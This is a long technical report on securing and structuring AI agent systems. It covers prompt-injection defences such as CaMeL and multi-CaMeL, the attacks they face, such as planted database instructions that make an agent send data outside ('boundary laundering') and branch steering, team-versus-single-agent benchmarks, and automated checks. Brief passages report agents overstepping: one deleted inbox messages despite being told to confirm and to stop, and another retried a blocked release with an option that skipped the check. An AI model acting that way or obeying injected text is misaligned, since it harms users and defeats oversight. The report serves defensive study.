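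**Plan-then-execute** lets tool results return to the model. The model lists its tool calls before it sees any untrusted data, and the harness permits only those calls. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email one fixed address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but cannot make the agent send another one. The agent cannot do tasks where the choice of action depends on what it finds. Permitted calls can also do harm when an attacker influences their inputs. For example, an agent whose plan is to find and move files might still move a private file to a public folder.

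For large sets of documents, the **map-reduce** pattern uses a separate model call to read each one. Each call has no dangerous tools and returns only a value in a fixed form, such as a number or a yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then processes these values. In the paper's example, an agent must find this month's invoices in a company's files and email them to the accounting department. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a real one, but the file cannot affect how the system treats other files. This holds only if the model that sends the email attaches the files without reading them. The pattern does not suit tasks that require comparing the text of documents, such as deciding whether two letters from a supplier contradict each other.

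The developer Simon Willison proposed the **dual-model** pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. Its answer is stored in a named variable, so the privileged model can request an email to "the address in variable A" without seeing the address. Ordinary code inserts the address when it runs the tool. The answer may be false or malicious, but the privileged model never sees it and so cannot follow any instructions in it. For the same reason, the privileged model cannot react to anything unexpected in the data.

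With **code-then-execute**, the privileged model writes a whole program before any untrusted data arrive. The program can call tools and send text to quarantined models. Unlike a fixed list of calls, it can also use conditions and loops to treat different cases differently. Because the system takes only the actions in the program, it cannot deal with a situation the model did not foresee.

**Context minimisation** guards against the user's own message, which most of the other patterns treat as trusted. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text designed to get a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The harness then removes the customer's message from the model's context, and the model writes its reply from the query and the results. The message can no longer influence the reply directly, although it may have influenced the query.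 The reply also cannot use any detail of the message that the query left out.

The paper analyses how these patterns could be applied to ten applications, from booking assistants to software engineering, but reports no measurements. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific applications. They think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees.

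*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines more exactly which tasks a fixed plan can handle. A task is data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain. Sending today's schedule to a known address can meet this definition. The request "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" does not, because the list determines what the agent has to do. Processing an invoice also depends on the data, but a program with three branches can handle it because the possible outcomes (pay, query or refuse) are known in advance.

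### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a detailed version of code-then-execute called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model that has no tools and returns the value in a required format.

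For the hypothetical invoice agent, the program might look like this in simplified form:

```
invoice = read_email(message)
details = quarantined_model(invoice, "supplier number, total, bank account")
order   = find_order(details.supplier_number)
if details.total == order.total:
    schedule_payment(details.bank_account, details.total)
```

A hidden line in the invoice cannot add a tool call to this program, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's bank account, and the program would then pay the wrong person. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call, its inputs and their labels against the designer's policy, and allows or denies the call.

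Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a policy that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would stop the fraudulent payment, but also every honest one, because the account and the amount always come from the email. The designer could take the account from the company's supplier list and the amount from the purchase order. But if each value inherits the labels of the data used to look it up, both still count as untrusted, because the program found them with a supplier number from the email. A person then has to approve the payment, or the designer has to write an exception.

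### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and 35 attacker goals. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) say CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks, but they cite a different paper for this figure.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. They ran each model on 949 combinations of task and attack in each configuration, and used CaMeL without policies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. In the last column, the agents use multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL.

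| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better models will make such designs unnecessary. The benchmark's attacks may not be strong enough, and in a large public competition, attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL restricts tool calls regardless of how an attack is worded.

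But the restriction makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In several runs, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the calling program continued. An order finder that returned a nearly matching order without a warning would cause the same failure, so the errors named in its interface contract matter even more here. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the model writes code for results it has not seen.

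Turning on policies further reduces the number of tasks CaMeL completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, for 48 runs per model. GPT-5.2 completed 32 runs and MiMo-v2.5 completed 34 with policies off, but each completed 18 with policies on. In the attack runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 with them.

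On this benchmark, the fixed program provided most of the protection. Adding the policies stopped the last 1% of attacks but cut completed work by nearly half. The benchmark probably understates the policies' value, because a determined attacker would concentrate on the openings the fixed program leaves. The completion rates have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points because there were only 16 tasks. Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with a system of their own.

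The fixed program does so well because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack requires an action that never appears in a program written for the user's task. In one exception, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore choose which tools the agent used, which the fixed program was supposed to prevent.

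Policies matter more when the agent plans as it goes. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time. It hides data from the planning model only when reading them would restrict the agent's later actions. A quarantined model can then read the hidden data and return a limited answer, such as yes or no. FIDES stopped all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark when it had suitable policies, but every design in the comparison, including FIDES, let some attacks through without them.

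### When protected agents instruct each other

The few attacks that succeeded against agents with CaMeL in the table above all had the same cause, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They demonstrate it with three CaMeL-protected agents. A user asks the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetches the records from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction. The orchestrator's privileged model never reads the records, but the program it wrote inserts the summary into the message that tells another agent what to send. That agent treats the whole message as a trusted request, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction and writes a program that also sends the data to an outside address.

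Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted data, and its agents can pass results to one another in their instructions, then some user request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan. This is true even if every agent is secure on its own.

Multi-CaMeL changes the interface between agents to prevent this. Each call to another agent has one field for the instruction and another for data, and the interpreter blocks any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the instruction and the names of the variables, but not their contents. On AssetOpsBench, the change reduced the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

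### Weaknesses in the labels and the plan

CaMeL's guarantees also depend on its interpreter tracking data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which it does not. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a secret number is below some limit. The interpreter labels the variable as secret if the program changes it but leaves it public otherwise, even though the unchanged value reveals that the number is not below the limit. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the interpreter, where it tracks no labels, and each failure can reveal a little more about secret data. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed programs, but it inherits the problem with skipped changes.

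Tallam and Miller raise more practical objections. CaMeL treats the user's request as safe, although somebody may have tricked the user into pasting malicious text into it. Using two models adds delay and expense, and a company with hundreds of tools has to maintain a policy for each one. Tallam and Miller propose several remedies, but support them partly with undocumented internal tests.

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies only when the call occurs, so a forbidden program may run for some time before the interpreter stops it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a map of all the paths a run could take and uses a standard verification tool to test rules on every path. For the invoice agent, one rule might be that the agent must compare the invoice with the purchase order before paying it. If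 a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so its program has to anticipate events such as cookie notices and failed clicks. The programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo, and even a correct program can take the wrong branch. The system kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction.

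On such a screen, a fake button can cause the quarantined model to return false information and make the program take a branch it already contains. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies are little help because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that limits in advance what each branch may do.

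### False values and hasty approvals

None of these designs can detect a well-formed value that is false. If an invoice shows a total of £4,800 for goods worth £480, the quarantined model will correctly return 4,800, which is a number in the right format and contains no instruction. To catch the error, the system has to compare the total with an independent record, such as the purchase order.

Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, shows what happens without such a record. Its planning model can decide, before any outside data arrive, that certain untrusted values may go to sensitive tools. This let it complete 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false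 payment request. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind, and Debenedetti and colleagues consider it outside the threats that CaMeL addresses. When Garby and colleagues removed these exceptions for untrusted values, the attack failed, but completed runs also fell, from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

Designers often leave such cases to a person, but people may approve too readily. Meta mentions users who confirm a warning blindly, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention tired or overloaded reviewers. Neither measured how often this happens. Tallam and Miller suggest asking for confirmation only when an action is risky enough, with the strictest approval for wire transfers and other irreversible or externally visible actions. In the hypothetical company, a person who had to approve every invoice might soon stop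 reading them. If the system asked only about new bank accounts and amounts that differ from the order, the person would be more likely to read each request carefully.

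## What splitting costs, and when one agent does better

In the six-module design, the hypothetical invoice agent passes its work across five boundaries. The boundaries that stop hidden instructions can also stop information that a later module needs. Suppose a supplier explains by email that the invoice covers only half the goods and the rest will follow next month. The reader's interface contract has no field for this explanation, so the comparer finds 50 items invoiced against 100 ordered, and the decider queries a correct invoice.

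### What a boundary costs

A designer can add a field for partial deliveries, but only after somebody has noticed the problem. Two modules may also make conflicting assumptions about something the contracts don't specify. If the contracts don't specify whether prices include tax, the reader might return prices with tax while the order finder returns prices without it. The comparer then reports a difference on every line. Such faults are hard to trace because the module that reports the problem worked correctly. Somebody has to read the records of several modules and work out what information each one had at the time.

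How splitting affects cost depends on how much information the parts have to exchange. A single agent rereads its growing history at every step. If each of the invented agent's 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 210,000 tokens of history for one invoice. Six modules that each start with an empty context read only 52,000, plus the short records that pass between them. The saving shrinks if every module needs the same long background, and agents that discuss a task can easily use more tokens than splitting saves. Discussion also slows the work because each agent has to wait for the others' replies.

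### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work without communicating and the system combines their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator that directs three subagents over several rounds. In a decentralised team, three agents debate until they settle on an answer. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents message each other.

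The first version of the paper, from December 2025, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, in 180 configurations. A later version added two sets of tasks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. Every arrangement used the same tools and task prompts. The table shows average success rates and leaves out the hybrid teams.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
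|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

The financial questions are easy to divide. One subagent can read a company's official filings while another reads the news, and the orchestrator needs only their findings. In the crafting game, each action uses up materials, which changes what the player can do next. Every kind of team did much worse than a single agent in that game, including the hybrid teams, which succeeded 35% of the time. On the other four sets, the best team was at most a few points better than a single agent. The two added sets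 had only 20 tasks each, so a single model's score on them has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues meant to give every arrangement the same budget, but they describe the matching inconsistently. They report equalising the total number of reasoning rounds in one passage and the number of tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, in another. The listed settings limit a single agent to 10 rounds but allow the three subagents of a centralised team up to 45 between them. On the first four task sets, centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per token, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. If the teams did have a larger budget, their gains on the financial questions are less impressive and their losses in the crafting game more striking.

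The number of turns grew quickly with team size. A single agent took 7 turns on average, a decentralised team 26, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724, where T is the number of turns and n is the number of agents. Under this formula, doubling a large team more than triples the turns, and a team of six would need about 69.

They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can do about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the coefficient that measures how the benefit of extra agents shrinks did not pass their stricter statistical tests. Its p-value was 0.105 after allowing for similarities among results from the same task set, and 0.084 after correction for multiple testing, both above the usual limit of 0.05. The result that did pass was that teams tend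 to do well where single agents do well.

The study's formula for choosing an arrangement also warrants caution. It picked the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best with each of them. The formula explains 37% of the variation in results across six task sets, down from 52% across the original four.

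### Two measures of error amplification

The error figures in the study's abstract are the easiest to misread. According to the December version, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, where amplification is defined as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The figures cannot fit this definition, because single agents failed 53% of the time on the first four task sets, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9.

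The later version separates trace-level from task-level measures. It classes 17.2 and 4.4 as trace-level figures, which come from analysing the text that agents produce during a run. They concern errors made along the way, many of which may never affect the final answer. The task-level measure compares how often finished tasks fail, and its values range from about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages for the first four task sets are consistent with these lower values. Independent teams failed 63% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

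The trace-level figures therefore don't mean that three independent agents at the hypothetical invoice company would make 17 times as many wrong payments. Trace-level amplification by itself also didn't help predict success once Kim and colleagues had accounted for other differences between the arrangements. The rate of factual errors, a separate measure, was on average 23% lower for teams whose agents could check one another than for single agents, and about 5% higher for independent teams.

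Splitting work also changed the types of error. Kim and colleagues build on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified 14 ways that teams of agents fail and grouped them into faults in the specification, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate verification. In their own experiments, Kim and colleagues counted how often an agent left out something established earlier. The rate was 16% to 25% for single agents, 24% for independent teams and 8% for centralised teams. An orchestrator that collects all the findings can therefore reduce the loss of information that splitting would otherwise cause. But teams also introduced a new type of error, in which agents misread messages or clashed over who should do what. The rate of these coordination failures was 2% in centralised teams and 12% in hybrid teams, where messages could take more routes.

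### How one false statement spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a single error through teams of agents built with six widely used software frameworks. The researchers gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice in its instructions about moving a data source, then counted how many agents came to rely on it.

In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even though some teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. In chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In teams with a central agent, it reached most of the other agents as soon as the central agent accepted it. The six cyber agencies described the same pattern in their scenario of agents that accept each other's false output.

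The experiment measures how far an error spreads once it is present, but not how often agents make such errors on their own. It was also a hard test for the reviewers, because an agent has little reason to doubt a believable notice in its team's instructions and cannot tell that the notice is out of date unless it can consult an independent source.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the false statement at round t. In the next round it is

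sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·(1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))),

where the product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. Here β is the probability that reading one affected output makes an agent rely on the statement, and δ is the probability that an affected agent recovers. While few agents are affected, the error grows if βρ > δ. The number ρ, called the spectral radius, depends on which agents read each other's output. If n agents all read one another, ρ is n − 1.

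For decentralised teams, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the error would grow even between two agents. For centralised teams, the fitted recovery rate was zero. The criterion doesn't work for a one-way chain. In that case ρ is zero, so the formula predicts no growth, but an error can still pass from each agent to the next.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in the central agent of two frameworks, it affected every agent. When they planted it in a worker instead, it affected 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. An orchestrator can therefore contain a worker's mistake, but its own mistakes reach every agent. The reader in the hypothetical invoice system is in a similar position, because all the later modules use the supplier number and amounts it returns.

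Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work goes on. The error spoiled an average of 1.0 rounds when a correction came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. This is weak evidence, because the measure counts faulty material produced before the correction and would rise with any delay. Their proposed defence splits each message into claims and records where each one came from, which would also help trace a failure to its source. They report that it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

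### Cognition and Anthropic

In June 2025, two companies that build agents seemed to give opposite advice. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes software. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, its co-founder Yan (2025) advised against dividing such work among several agents. Anthropic described the research system mentioned earlier, in which an orchestrator directs subagents that search for information.

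Yan argues that context gets lost when agents hand work to each other. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with him, compares these handoffs to a game of telephone and gives the example of copying the video game Flappy Bird. If one agent draws the scenery and another the bird, each has to make choices about style and scale that nobody wrote down, and the two halves may not fit together. People would talk it over, but Yan doubted that the agents of the time could communicate much more reliably than a single agent could do the whole job, because knowing what to tell a colleague takes considerable intelligence.

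One of Yan's principles, according to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, is that an agent should receive the full record of the work so far, not just a message describing its subtask. This conflicts with the narrow interfaces recommended in the last two sections, because a full record would also pass on any hidden instructions and earlier mistakes. The principle is easier to accept for an agent working on its own company's code than for one that opens email from strangers.

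Anthropic's case for splitting work rests on an internal research test in which a team of agents, with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did much better than a single agent. But Anthropic also reported that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra tokens rather than from the division of work.

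Kim and colleagues' results raise a doubt about making the stronger model the orchestrator. In their web research tests, teams with a weaker orchestrator and stronger subagents scored 2 to 5 points higher than teams with the roles reversed, for all three model families. The differences are small, and neither arrangement did as well as a team using only the stronger model.

The two companies were mostly writing about different work. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, compared their posts. According to Plushcap's summary, both posts support the view that reading is easier to divide than writing. Several agents can search different sources at once without interfering with each other, but if they edit the same program, one may change something that another depends on. The financial questions and the crafting game in Kim and colleagues' study differ in much the same way.

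Cognition later changed its position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan describes what the company has learned from building multi-agent systems itself. According to the summary in gu-log's *context-engineering*, the post appeared ten months after the first one and presents three designs that work in practice. In the first, a reviewer examines proposed code without seeing how it was written, and finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58% of them severe. In the second, an agent consults other leading models. In the third, a manager agent divides up a job and combines the results. All three keep the writing in a single thread, and the other agents contribute only information and advice.

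The reviewer is an exception to Yan's earlier principle of sharing the full record. A separate context seems to help with checking, perhaps because the reviewer doesn't inherit the assumptions that led to the mistake. The figures come from the company that sells the product and don't include how many severe bugs the reviewer missed.

### Do better models make the structure unnecessary?

Some structure exists only because a model cannot yet do the whole job. Yan's first post gives an example. In early coding agents, a large model often described a change in words and a small model then edited the file. The small model would misread slightly ambiguous instructions and make the wrong edit. By mid-2025, a single model more often decided on the change and made it in one action, which removed the handoff where these mistakes occurred.

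Kim and colleagues tested strong and weak models on the same software and command-line tasks. With GPT-5 nano, a small model, a single agent fixed 5% of the software problems and a centralised team fixed 35%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent fixed 75% and no team fixed more than 70%. Across both task sets, the best of the four teams beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, but in only one of the nine where it scored 45% or more.

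This pattern fits the idea that stronger models need less help, but it exaggerates the difference. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the scores favours the teams. Each score also covers only 20 tasks, so some single agents fell below 45% by chance and were easy to beat.

Newer models also did better in teams on the web research tasks. A single agent using GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of them, and the best team on 48%. The figures were 36% and 50% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and 34% and 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. All three models score the same on a general index of ability, so a designer could not have used it to predict which of them would benefit most. A company that changes its model would have to run the comparison again on its own tasks.

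A high success rate is also no reason to remove a security boundary, such as the one between the reader and the payer in the hypothetical invoice system. Better models may lose less performance to such boundaries, though. In the industrial maintenance tests, CaMeL lowered performance less for the two strongest models than it did on average.

### Where to draw the line

A reasonable rule is to split work when the subtasks share little context and a person or program can check each output, and to give one agent the decisions that depend on one another. For example, several agents can research a company's finances in parallel, but they get in each other's way when they share one stock of materials.

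Steps that build on one another can still be split up if each receives everything it needs, as each call in MAKER did. Splitting is harder when the relevant information is too large or too vague to put in the contract, such as the reasons behind the choices made in half-finished software.

Under this rule, the hypothetical company could safely process a thousand invoices in a thousand separate runs, as long as the runs share one record of which orders the company has already paid. Otherwise two runs might each pay an invoice for the same delivery. But it would be a mistake to give each line of an invoice to a different agent and let each decide whether its difference from the order is small enough to ignore. A supplier who overcharged by 2% on all forty lines would pass every check. More generally, a module that receives only a fragment of a task may not detect that the whole is harmful.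 One module should therefore receive all the differences and decide whether they are small enough to ignore.

The company can test the remaining boundaries on invoices it has already processed by hand. It can run one agent and the six-module version on the same few hundred invoices, with the same token budget, and count the wrong payments and unnecessary queries from each. If the single agent does better, the company could merge the order finder, comparer and decider, which mainly divide up the work, but it should still keep the reader away from the payment system.

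## Automated and human checks between steps

However the work is divided, a wrong result can pass from one step to the next unless something stops it. Asking the model to be careful is not enough, because the system does not necessarily enforce an instruction given in ordinary language. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

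### What makes a check binding

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets four conditions that a check must meet to be more than advice. First, the verdict must come from a different component than the one that produced the output. That component can be ordinary code or a separate model call, preferably to a different model. Second, a controller made of ordinary code must enforce the verdict, so that the agent cannot continue after a rejection. Third, each check must examine only one level of the work (a single step, the combined intermediate results or the final answer), so that a rejection shows which part to redo. Fourth, the system must limit the number of rejections, and once it reaches the limit, it must decline to answer and report which level failed.

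In the hypothetical invoice agent, the harness could add up the invoice lines the reader returned and compare the sum with the total. If they differed, it would not call the order finder. After three failures, it would send the invoice to a person with a note that the lines do not match the total. If the reader checked its own sum and decided whether to continue, the arrangement would fail the first two conditions.

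### A small test of the idea

Afoud and Wu started from ReAct, a common agent design in which one model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and decides when to stop. They added coded checks for problems such as an empty answer, a tool error or an answer of the wrong type. Some versions also had a planner that split the question into subtasks, or model judges that reviewed plans and answers. Each of the five test questions required the agent to link four facts from a set of twenty paragraphs. Every version used the same small model, with 8 billion parameters.

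| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain agent with planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Coded checks | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Coded checks and planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Coded checks, planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The plain agents never finished. They reached their limit of 12 steps or, without that limit, kept calling the same tool until the model's provider refused further requests.

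This is weak evidence for the checks. The second pass over the questions repeated the first exactly, so the eight correct answers are four answers counted twice. Afoud and Wu say the two passes also matched for the version with coded checks and a planner, but that cannot be right if only one of its ten runs was correct. The versions with checks also had three loop controls, one of which stops the agent from repeating a tool call. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone may have prevented the endless loops. No version gave a wrong final answer, so the pilot could not show whether the checks catch convincing mistakes.

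The coded checks rejected 24 outputs, and in eight cases the agent then gave a different answer that passed. The model judges rejected three outputs, and in one case the agent then gave a different answer that passed. Its first output in that case was a placeholder, which three lines of code could have detected. Afoud and Wu therefore suggest running a judge during development and writing a coded rule for each mistake it repeatedly catches. The judge that reviewed plans didn't help, because it rejected all five for failing to guarantee what a search would return, which no plan can do.

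In one failed run, the second subtask returned a person's name and the third treated it as a region. Each result had passed its own check because it had the expected type and appeared in one of the paragraphs. A check comparing each subtask's output with the input the next one needed would have caught the error, but the pilot had no such check.

### From exact rules to human judgement

The table lists the main kinds of check, starting with the most exact.

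| Check | Invoice example | What a pass can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type rules | The total is a number and the due date exists | The next module can read the record | That the values are right |
| Arithmetic and database lookups | The lines add up to the total; the supplier is on the company's list | The values agree with each other and with the records | That the records are correct, or that the agent chose the right one |
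| Running tests | The bank's test system accepts the payment file | The output works in the cases tried | That it works in other cases |
| Policy rules | No payment goes out without a purchase order | The action obeys the written rule | That the rule suits the case |
| Comparison with a source | The bank details match the text of the invoice | The agent did not invent or miscopy them | That the source is honest |
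| A second model's judgement | Another model decides whether the supplier's email explains a partial delivery | The output looks reasonable to a second reader | That it is right, or that hidden instructions did not sway the verdict |
| Human approval | A manager reviews a payment to a new account | Somebody with knowledge outside the system accepted it | That the person read it carefully |

Ordinary code can carry out the first four and often the fifth. A coded check gives the same result on the same input every time, but it can still be wrong. The wrong order at step 6 of the earlier example would pass a format rule and a database lookup, because it exists and belongs to the right supplier. If the supplier had printed an order number on the invoice, comparing the two would expose the mistake.

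### How often automated checks are wrong

An imperfect check has a catch rate, d, which is the share of wrong outputs it stops, and a false rejection rate, f, which is the share of right outputs it stops. Many studies report only how often a check agrees with people, a single figure that combines the two rates.

Even coded checks can be unreliable. In *SCALECUA* (2026), automatically generated check programs agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 computer tasks. In *OpenComputer* (2026), coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95. The code could inspect each application's final state, while the judge worked from screenshots that showed only part of a long log. For the invoice agent, querying the payment system likewise gives better evidence than a screenshot of its confirmation page.

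Model judges vary widely in accuracy. *D3-Gym* (2026) compared a judge using GPT-5.2 with one human on 52 outputs. The judge accepted no bad outputs but rejected four of the good ones (about 13%). *PROBE* (2026) used a judge to decide whether agents had followed policies that call for interpretation. In 207 cases, it caught 38 of the 42 violations that people found (90%) but also flagged 121 of the 165 cases that people considered acceptable (73%).

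A judge can also produce a score instead of a verdict, leaving the designer to choose a cut-off. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that such scores alone give no guarantee about how often the resulting decision is wrong, and offers a statistical method for controlling the false rejection rate.

A check that blocks fewer harmless actions can also let more dangerous ones through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower stage with written reasoning rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9%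 to 30%.

This judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a wrong decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A request to tidy up some proposed code, for example, did not clearly authorise overwriting its history.

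### What to do after a rejection

The simplest response to a failed check is to run the step again with the same input. This suits random errors, such as a misread digit. The harness should leave the rejected answer out of the new context, because including it could lead to further mistakes.

The harness can also send the model the reason for the rejection, such as "the lines add up to £4,820 but the total is £4,280", and have it try again. This helps if the model can use the reason to find its mistake, but the model might also change a line just to make the sum fit. Anthropic records a case in which a check blocked a software release and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for other routes after a refusal, which is often useful but can defeat the purpose of the refusal. Claude Code's harness therefore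 returns the reason with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.

Repair means the code corrects the output itself. This is safe for changes of form, such as rewriting a date in the company's usual style. Repairing content is riskier because it requires guessing what the model meant. A formatting error can also be a sign of faulty reasoning, as it was in MAKER.

If these responses fail, the harness can stop the run, but it must then return an explicit error that no later program could mistake for a result. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had ended the orchestrator's work, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

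The last response is to send a person the rejected output and the rule it broke. Claude Code does this after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. When nobody is available to answer, it ends the run.

Any response has to remove the error from everything that already depends on it. If the harness corrects an invoice total after the comparer has used it, the comparer has to run again. Wang and colleagues had a model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample included only failed runs, it would have missed most runs in which a response worked, so these figures cannot show how often responses work in general.

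### How accurate the accepted outputs are

Suppose the harness repeats a step until the check accepts the output. On each attempt, the agent produces a right output that passes with probability p(1 − f), and a wrong output that passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The share of accepted outputs that are right is therefore

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the denominator, which is the probability that an attempt passes.

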